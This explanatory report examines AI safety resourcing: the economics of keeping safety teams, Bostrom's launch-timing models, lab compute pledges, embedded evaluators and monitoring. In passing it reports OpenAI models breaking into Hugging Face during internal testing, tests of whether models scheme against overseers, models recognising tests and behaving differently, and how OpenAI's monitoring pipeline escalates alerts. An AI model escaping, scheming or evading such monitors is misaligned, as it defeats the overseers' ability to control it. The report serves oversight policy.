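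These figures hold only if the lab would notice the warning without the team, which may be optimistic if the team's job was to look for warnings. If the lab alone would miss half of the warnings, and one in five missed warnings led to the harm, the team would be worth $128 million a year.

A smaller team may be better value than keeping the full team or none. Suppose a core group costing $10 million a year would cut the rebuilding time from a year to three months and the rebuilding cost to $40 million. The lab's expected yearly loss would fall from $56 million to about $17 million, a saving of about $39 million. A full team costing $45 million a year would still cost less than the original $56 million expected loss, but the extra $35 million spent on it each year would save at most another $17 million.

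Quiet years should lower the estimated warning rate, just as they lower an estimated hazard rate. If the lab's first estimate carries the same weight as a record of one warning in ten years, four quiet years reduce the team's value from $56 million a year to $40 million. A lab that paid $45 million a year for the team would then have a case for closing the team, unless the lab's newer models were more dangerous.

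### Why a team should survive some bad years

Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1989) models a company that must pay a fixed sum each time it enters a market where the price moves at random. The company should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, and leave only when the price is well below them. Between the two thresholds, it should stay in the market if it is already there and stay out otherwise. Economists call this hysteresis.

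The same model can describe a safety team if we replace the price with the yearly value of the team's protection. Suppose the team costs $10 million a year to run, $40 million to rebuild, and nothing to close. Suppose also that the interest rate is 2.5% and the value of the protection moves up or down by about 10% in a typical year. The lab should keep the team until that value falls to about $7.7 million. If it has no team, it should wait to start one until the value reaches $14.7 million. If the value moves by 20% in a typical year, the thresholds are about $6.5 million and $18 million.

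The lab should accept a loss of up to $2.3 million a year, or up to $3.5 million in the more volatile case, to avoid paying $40 million again if the danger returns. This decision depends on the cost of the next rebuild, not on money already spent, so it would be the same if the lab had inherited the team for free. In Dixit's model, a company that pays to return is back in business immediately, but a lab has to wait for its new team to be ready, which is another reason to keep the old one.

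The exact thresholds shouldn't carry much weight. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a 1989 paper, found that the gap between them tends to widen as the cost of restarting rises, but that the effect of volatility depends on the kind of shocks a company faces. The model does give a lab a reason to consider rebuilding costs and how the danger is likely to change before it cuts a team after one or two disappointing years. But it also implies that a lab with no team can have a sound financial reason to delay starting one, even when the protection is worth 40% more than it costs. Two labs facing the same danger could then have very different levels of protection simply because one had built a team years earlier.

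### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Labs and governments face a much larger timing decision over when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the launch as an act that might kill everyone or might save most people now alive from dying of old age. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist today and leaves out future generations. On this view, delay does great harm because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation but might do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon.

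His simplest model has only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, and everyone then faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching increases their expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, which is true for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

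Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Bostrom assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. Expected lifespan is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g),

where g is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If it shrinks by 10% a year, g is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. A project that starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months. If the risk shrinks by 50% a year, it is worth waiting 2.6 years, until the risk is down to 3.4%. With no safety progress at all, there is nothing to wait for. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

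These answers depend heavily on the person-affecting premise. Suppose planners care only about whether humanity survives, and other extinction risks total 0.1% a year. With the same 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they should wait about 29 years instead of eight months, until the risk is below 1%. Differences in values can therefore account for most of the disagreement over how long to wait, even among people who agree on every fact about the technology.

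Bostrom's case for pausing late depends on a further assumption, that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one set of scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months after the system is finished, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the system is ready today and carries a 20% risk, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years, which covers both periods of faster progress and cuts the risk to about 10%. If the initial risk is 1%, the best plan is to launch immediately. The best wait is 3.6 months for a 5% risk and 6.3 years for an 80% risk.

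If planners could also control how quickly the system arrives, hurrying would be better in many of these scenarios. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, with the risk starting at 20% and falling by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan would be to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

Bostrom also considers a case in which the initial risk is unknown but tests can reveal something about it. Planners then do better with a rule that responds to the results than with a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both, just as Pindyck's government benefits from waiting to see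 how bad the pollution is. The tests help this much, he notes, only if those in charge are willing to act on them.

The fast progress at the end is a guess, and nobody has measured it for a system of this kind. Pachocki expects one of OpenAI's main monitoring methods to get weaker as models improve, so a finished superintelligence might be harder to study than its predecessors. Bostrom's model also places the whole AI catastrophe risk at launch, as if an unreleased system were safe, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. If a finished system can escape or be stolen during the pause, some of the waiting should come before the system exists. Hurrying through development would also leave less time for precautions that take a long time to build.

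Bostrom gives several reasons real pauses might go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while training is on hold, making progress more abrupt when training resumes. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban. He therefore doesn't claim his models support any particular policy.

Many readers objected to the premise. On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that caring about children favors a later launch, but caring about aging parents favors an earlier one. He also said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought *Optimal Timing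 for Superintelligence* too often stated its conclusions without that qualification. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Habryka's complaint about the missing "if" is fair, and the simplest model shows why it matters. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of people who die at launch. Under the model, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then be justified if the other 3% went on to live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, even among those who care only about people alive today. His later models include some risk aversion, which lengthens the waits, but they still add up years of life without accounting for whether those who bear the risk have agreed to it.

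Another commenter pointed out that the models leave out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else forever. Bostrom also argues that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, takes the opposite view in *Full speed ahead*. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the push for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances.

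Better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. If the annual death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before launch, the best pause for a finished system with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future less. Bostrom agrees that progress against aging by other means would justify a slower approach.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the value of a late pause depends on the work done during it. Researchers with access to the finished system can reduce the risk fastest in the first 3.6 months. To use that time, a lab needs safety researchers who already know its systems, chips it can give them immediately and a secure place to run the model. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that arranging the secure place alone can take weeks. A lab that started hiring and freeing up chips only after the pause began could lose most of those months, without reducing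 the harm from the delay.

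## How much computing power has been reserved for safety, and who should give it up?

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety research. In July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and it promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation.

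### What OpenAI promised

The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is much less than a fifth of what it would have later. It also didn't specify how that compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The first option would provide four times as much compute as the second.

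In practice, the team's chips came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests, even though the team's total was far below a fifth. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

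Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other sources were anonymous and gave no figure for what the team received, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

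US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied in 2024 that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said that it was still keeping this commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports the second claim, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than AI safety. Under the broader description, work to stop a current chatbot from giving dangerous advice could count too.

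The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could have given the effort almost nothing for three years without breaking the literal promise. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether it will keep that promise.

### How growth shrinks a fixed promise

A fifth of one year's compute becomes a small share of the total when the total grows quickly. If compute grows fourfold a year, the pledged fifth falls to 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. Anthropic's spending on compute grew at that rate between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). OpenAI's supply has grown more slowly. Osmonbekov's figure is a 9.5-fold rise since 2023, or a little over twofold a year if the rise took three years.

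| Time since the pledge | Share of total compute if the total grows fourfold a year | Share if it grows 9.5-fold in three years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| One year | 5% | 9.4% |
| Two years | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Three years | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Four years | 0.08% | 1.0% |

If safety gets the full amount every year, which is the most generous reading, the pledge would come to about 3% of all the compute OpenAI uses over the four years at the slower growth rate, and 0.4% at fourfold growth. If the pledge meant 5% a year, those shares would be 0.8% and 0.1%.

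A growing lab also gives up a smaller share of its compute if it keeps the promise late. A lab that hands over the chips immediately gives up a fifth of its compute, but at the end of the fourth year the same amount is less than a hundredth of a fast-growing lab's supply. A promise of 20% of whatever compute the lab has at the time would remove the incentive to delay, although the lab would then have to expand its safety work as fast as the rest of its business.

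### What labs spend now

The most recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development carried out by AI took about 12%.

Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is below 6%, because the company also uses chips to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models, so research took about 60% of the combined spending. If that split still held in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6% of the total. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports. The 6% figure covers only one week and depends on what Gan describes as best-effort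 labels.

More detailed financial accounts wouldn't be enough to show how much compute AI companies use for safety. Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI could use these to separate research compute from inference, but it has no figure for safety at either company. Anthropic's own filing for a share sale, which Gan cites, describes its compute as a single pool, assessed "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they have a much harder time telling whether a training run is for safety or capability.

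The same computing power often serves both safety and commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its makers didn't want, and also makes it easier to sell. A lab under pressure to report a higher safety share could relabel such work as safety without reallocating any computing power, and doing so wouldn't necessarily be dishonest.

Some outsiders have tried to estimate the split from what labs publish. A LessWrong post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, collected the titles and dates of labs' research outputs, had a Google model judge how likely each was to be about safety, and estimated how each company's safety share changed over time. The post warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a paper listed in an index isn't equivalent to a blog post on a company's website. The method is also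 a poor measure of compute, because one training experiment can use more chips than a hundred short papers, and labs have good commercial reasons not to publish their capability research.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly report how they allocate compute. Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, to check its compute allocation and other measurements. Evaluators with that access could look at individual workloads and question how they were labeled. Their results would be comparable between labs only if the labs agreed on what counts as safety.

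### Why 20% for monitoring is a different 20%

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored is separate from its 2023 pledge. The pledge was for research, and OpenAI measured it against a stock of compute fixed in July 2023. The estimate is for monitoring models as they run, after the company widened its coverage in the summer of 2026.

The system's small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of trouble, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the computing power required varies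 substantially between workloads.

The overhead's share of total compute depends on how much inference the system monitors. If monitored inference were 30% of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would be 6% of the total, and if it were 5%, the overhead would be 1%. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson described the cost as part of internal research, so it could appear in the company's accounts as research compute, safety compute or both.

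Unlike research with lasting results, monitoring also protects people only while it runs. A lab could double the computing power it uses for monitoring by running twice as many agents, without learning anything new about how to make them safe. But monitoring grows automatically with the activity it covers, unlike the 2023 pledge. A law or promise about safety compute would need to specify whether monitoring counts. If it does, a lab could meet the target without doing any additional research.

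How soon safety teams get scarce compute matters, as well as how large their share is. When OpenAI moved its Astra workloads to a more secure environment in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. That probably helped those teams more than a somewhat larger share would have if they couldn't use it until the move was finished.

### Proposed minimums

According to Gan, the researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The same share of compute would be more than five times Anthropic's 6%. But the target also covers ethical use, and budgets also pay for staff, so a lab could meet it while reserving less than a third of its compute for safety.

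*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, proposes a much larger change. Its main compute rule would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The project offers this as one of several ways to slow development, and would apply it aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering.

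| Figure | What the percentage refers to | Approximate share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | 2% by late 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety work in July 2026: 6% | Research and development compute | 4% |
| OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026: 20% | The inference compute being monitored | Unknown |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum: one third | Research and development budgets | 20% |
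| AI Futures Project's safety minimum: 25% | All compute | 25% |

The Anthropic and Bengio rows are based on the assumption that research takes 60% of a lab's compute. The Bengio row is also calculated as if a budget were spent entirely on compute.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because a lab knows more about its own experiments than any inspector and most projects will probably involve some of both. The group would therefore have auditors check whether the lab has published the work, which is easier to verify. Suppose an experiment costs a lab $10 million and would give it a $30 million advantage over its rivals if it kept the result secret. If the lab has to publish, it still pays the $10 million, but its rivals get the result for free and most of the advantage disappears. The lab then has little reason to run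 the experiment on compute it has set aside for safety.

But publication can make the safety research worse. A lab won't want to use its best models and secret training methods in experiments if it has to release all the code, so its researchers may study older or simpler systems instead. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress on capability was published.

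The project would also start with a minimum of about 5% of all compute and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were working. The initial 5% would be low enough to do no harm even if labs spent it all on capability research, and for Anthropic it might be only slightly more than it already uses for safety. Alternatively, labs could keep the research secret and have auditors judge whether it is safety work and how much it would help the lab's own models. That would protect commercial secrets, but it would require the judgment that publishing the research was meant to avoid.

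Even with publication, the project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research, doubling the amount that the rule appears to allow. A lab might also gain from having a result a few months before its rivals, so auditors would need to enforce prompt publication.

Labs could abuse the minimum for customers too. A lab might sell compute to an outside company that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the ban if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

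No minimum reserve of computing power for safety is in force. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors check their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research and doesn't specify who should give any up.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

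Gan's allocation paper compares taking more compute for safety from a lab's capability research with taking it from the lab's customers. In his baseline, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. He reuses the scenario from his work on risk ceilings, an 18-month transition with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator tries to minimize that chance, but it can't delay any step in capability by more than 12 months or take more than a set amount of service from customers.

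In the main case, customers can lose 11.5% of the value of 18 months of service, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute customers use. If their share of compute falls from 45% to i, they lose a fraction 1 − √(i/45%) of the value. Setting this equal to 11.5% gives a customer share of 35.2%, so the lab can raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8% without slowing capability research. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57.7%.

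Taking compute from capability research slows progress, but by less than the size of the cut. If research gets half its usual share, the 18 months become about 22. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's baseline, the extra time for safety research matters more, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

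Taking compute from capability research can also hurt customers more than taking it from them directly, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will free up once the final system is finished. If customers can use all of that compute, their share will jump to 95% at the end, and delaying the jump is a large loss. Customers then lose about 68% more from each percentage point taken from research than from each point taken from them directly. That is too much for 25% more safety, so the extra compute should come from customers.

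If customers can't use any of the released compute, their share stays at 45%. A point taken from research then hurts them about 6% less than a point taken from them directly, so capability research should contribute. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Customers are the better source if they could use more than that, and capability research is better if they could use less.

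The threshold moves a great deal when some of the assumptions change.

| Change to the baseline | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of their services | 106.5% |
| Value rises with the fourth root of customer compute | 239.9% |
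| Value rises with the three-quarters power of customer compute | 42.9% |
| The transition takes 36 months | 60.9% |

A threshold above 100% means that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. The length of the transition, which forecasters argue about most, makes almost no difference. What matters far more is how quickly the value customers get from each additional chip declines. Gan cites estimates of how customers respond to prices, which suggest that this value declines very quickly. That would favor taking compute from research.

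Who should give up compute also depends on how the lab divides it now. Under the other baseline assumptions, if capability research has more than 64% of the lab's compute, the extra safety compute should come from research, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that Anthropic should now take extra safety compute from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could still be below 64%. The answer can also reverse from one year's accounts to the next, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent rule.

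A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion and doesn't depend on guessing what customers will be able to use in two years. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its computing capacity and that its strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that Anthropic values using compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by selling it, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator wouldn't count one lab's lead over another as a public benefit, so it would value some of that research less than the lab does.

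The AI Futures Project's minimums take far more compute from capability research than Gan's main case does. Applied to his baseline, they would cut capability research's share from 50% to 5% and give more to both customers and safety. By Gan's formula, the 18 months would become about 33, or 28 if safety research also advanced capability as much as the project assumes. Those are delays of about 15 and 10 months, and only the second is within Gan's 12-month limit, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Whether the plan is acceptable could therefore depend on how much safety research advances capability.

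### Why Gan would spend early

Much of the reduction in risk in Gan's model comes from when the lab uses its safety compute. The best plan that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of the lab's compute in safety research, then lowers that share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 57.7% under a constant share that requires the same sacrifice from customers. A simpler plan with a single drop, from 25.8% to 5%, reduces it to 52.1%. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the best plan by less than one percentage point.

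Early research protects against more of the danger, because most of the danger is still to come. Reserving compute early also takes less service away from customers. The lab has fewer chips at the start and its models are less useful, so a tenth of its capacity provides much less service than it will a year later. In Gan's baseline, compute growth alone is enough to make the ratio of safety compute to customer compute fall by at least 10% a month whenever the regulator is free to adjust both.

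OpenAI's pledge encouraged the opposite, since a lab that keeps a fixed promise as cheaply as possible will provide most of the compute at the end. The AI Futures Project's minimum would also rise over time, from 5% to 25%. That could still fit with Gan's plan if governments tested the small minimum now and had the larger one ready before the dangerous period began. The project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the start of that period, so the testing might have to be quick.

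Gan's argument for acting early depends on safety research being about as productive at the start as at the end. Acting late would be better only if a month of research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the 18 months. The increase is far larger in Bostrom's scenarios for a late pause. In some of them, the risk falls by 5% a year before the system is finished and at a yearly rate of 70% just afterwards, which is more than a 20-fold rise in productivity on Gan's measure. If Bostrom is right, a lab should hold back much of its safety effort until it has the finished system to study. Nobody has measured this increase, so a lab that used all its safety effort early would also be taking a risk.

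Spending early also requires the lab to know when the dangerous period has started. If it raises safety's share of compute to a third two years too soon, customers lose service for two extra years. If it waits for proof, it loses the months in which the compute would have helped most. Gan's plan also raises the share at once, but a lab that had been using 5% would first need to find people and experiments for nearly seven times as much compute.

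### How much the risk figures show

Gan says his results follow from a set of judgments and aren't estimates of the real danger. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75% and 18-month figures, said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers as illustrations. The split of compute is also an assumption.

The most important judgment is how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project suggested that good regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning, and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to have that effect. The model is therefore not evidence that safety compute reduces risk, because Gan assumed that it does.

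Gan also runs a case with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, in which the best customer-funded plan lowers it to 14%. This adds little independent support for the plan, because he scales the effect of the pause to match the lower starting risk. The plan therefore removes about 49% of the total hazard over the 18 months in both cases. If safety research is much less productive than he assumes, the reduction would be smaller at any starting risk.

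The figures also exclude danger after the final system is finished. Gan assumes that the danger ends then, perhaps because a system still under control could help to make its successors safe. If running the system remained dangerous at first, and the danger faded only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe in his model would be nearly 100% at full speed and still over 99% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

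Some of this uncertainty matters little for deciding how to divide the compute. Gan tested fixed rules in 13 versions of the model, with different assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten versions where safety research didn't also advance capability, a regulator who chose a rule without knowing which version was true did almost as well as one who knew. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, the chance of catastrophe was at most 0.15 percentage points higher.

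When safety research did advance capability, the difference reached 5.9 points if customers could use all the released compute. Customers then got better models sooner, which made up for part of the service they had lost, so the regulator could have justified more safety work. In Gan's test, learning in advance whether safety research would advance capability would have removed all of that difference, while learning whether the research was unusually unproductive would have removed none of it. Auditors who can tell how much a safety budget is helping to build stronger models would therefore be valuable even if nobody could tell how much danger the research removes.

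## What keeps a standing red team useful between alarms?

Auditors and red teamers both need months inside a lab to learn what its experiments are for. But labs have more often brought in outsiders briefly before a release. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before deployment. For GPT-5, these groups tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme against its overseers, and how well it could carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

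### What a test before release misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A lab often uses a model internally long before the public can, and a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every run and how staff respond to an alert. A tester who receives only the finished model can't see any of this, and the model may recognize the test and behave differently. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the break-in did happen during internal testing.

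A standing team also keeps skills that are slow to acquire. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation group later became METR, audited Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that staff who read the final audit realized that if they had known the auditors' approach, they could have helped them find more. Getting a model to perform near its limits is a research problem, and most of the people who know how to do it work at the labs.

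Building the tests takes time too. Over six months, eight people put about two person-years of work into a single test of social bias called BBQ. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to get it running. A team assembled after an alarm would have to start with jobs like these, which is why most of the value in the earlier keep-or-disband calculation came from avoiding exposure while a new team gets ready.

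Regular visits are a compromise, because a team that comes once a year can leave a long gap in a field where the models change every few months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wasn't tied to a release and covered the companies' most capable internal models, but the assessment window closed on March 16, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

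### What the team costs

Besides salaries, the team needs compute for its experiments and access to systems that the lab treats as trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar embedded evaluators from working at two labs at once, so the few qualified people could cover fewer labs.

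Red teaming also takes time from the lab's own researchers. Anthropic expected the 2023 audit to be straightforward, but had to provide full-time help, which took resources from its internal evaluations. Fixing the flaws a red team finds takes more time, and the more it finds, the more work its colleagues have. A busy manager may well prefer a team that finds five flaws to one that finds 50.

### Who pays, and who can publish

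A lab with an internal red team pays the testers, decides whether to keep them and controls what the public learns. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added more independent outside teams, on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six evaluators with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

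These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. On November 5, under its newer access, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and could share its main conclusions freely, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

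On November 16, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire. Transluce studies AI behavior, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares its role to contract work.

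*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week Transluce project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute and equipment and approves the staff. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can report the refusal. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

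| Team | Who pays | Who can end it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's internal red team | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic, according to one critic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, except for compute and equipment | It ends after six weeks unless both sides agree to more | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on results about internal models |
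| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The government or legislature | The institute, within its agreements with labs |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Von Arx values such conversations because employees "tell you what you’re missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

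A six-week or four-month pilot is also closer to a long visit than to a standing team. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If each pilot ends before the next begins, the assessors will lose some of the familiarity with OpenAI's systems that justified putting them inside the company.

Payment is another weak point. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Governments already fund some testing. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and later reported a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,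 roughly an eighth of the later British figure. A lab can't close either institute, but both were set up to test models under voluntary agreements, so a lab could make their work much harder by withdrawing access.

### Why people miss rare threats

Even a well-funded team with full access can get worse at noticing danger if it rarely sees any. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

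The volunteers gave up sooner when tools were rare. After a long run of empty pictures, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so people search less before saying it. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared if people could take back their last answer, which suggests that some were slips of the hand. But *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues, 2007) found the effect again in harder searches where slips couldn't explain it. People could still tell a target from clutter about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before they said "yes."

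Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted known breast cancer cases into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the images showed cancer.

One remedy is to plant test cases, as airports do with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback also helped people stay alert through the long stretches that followed.

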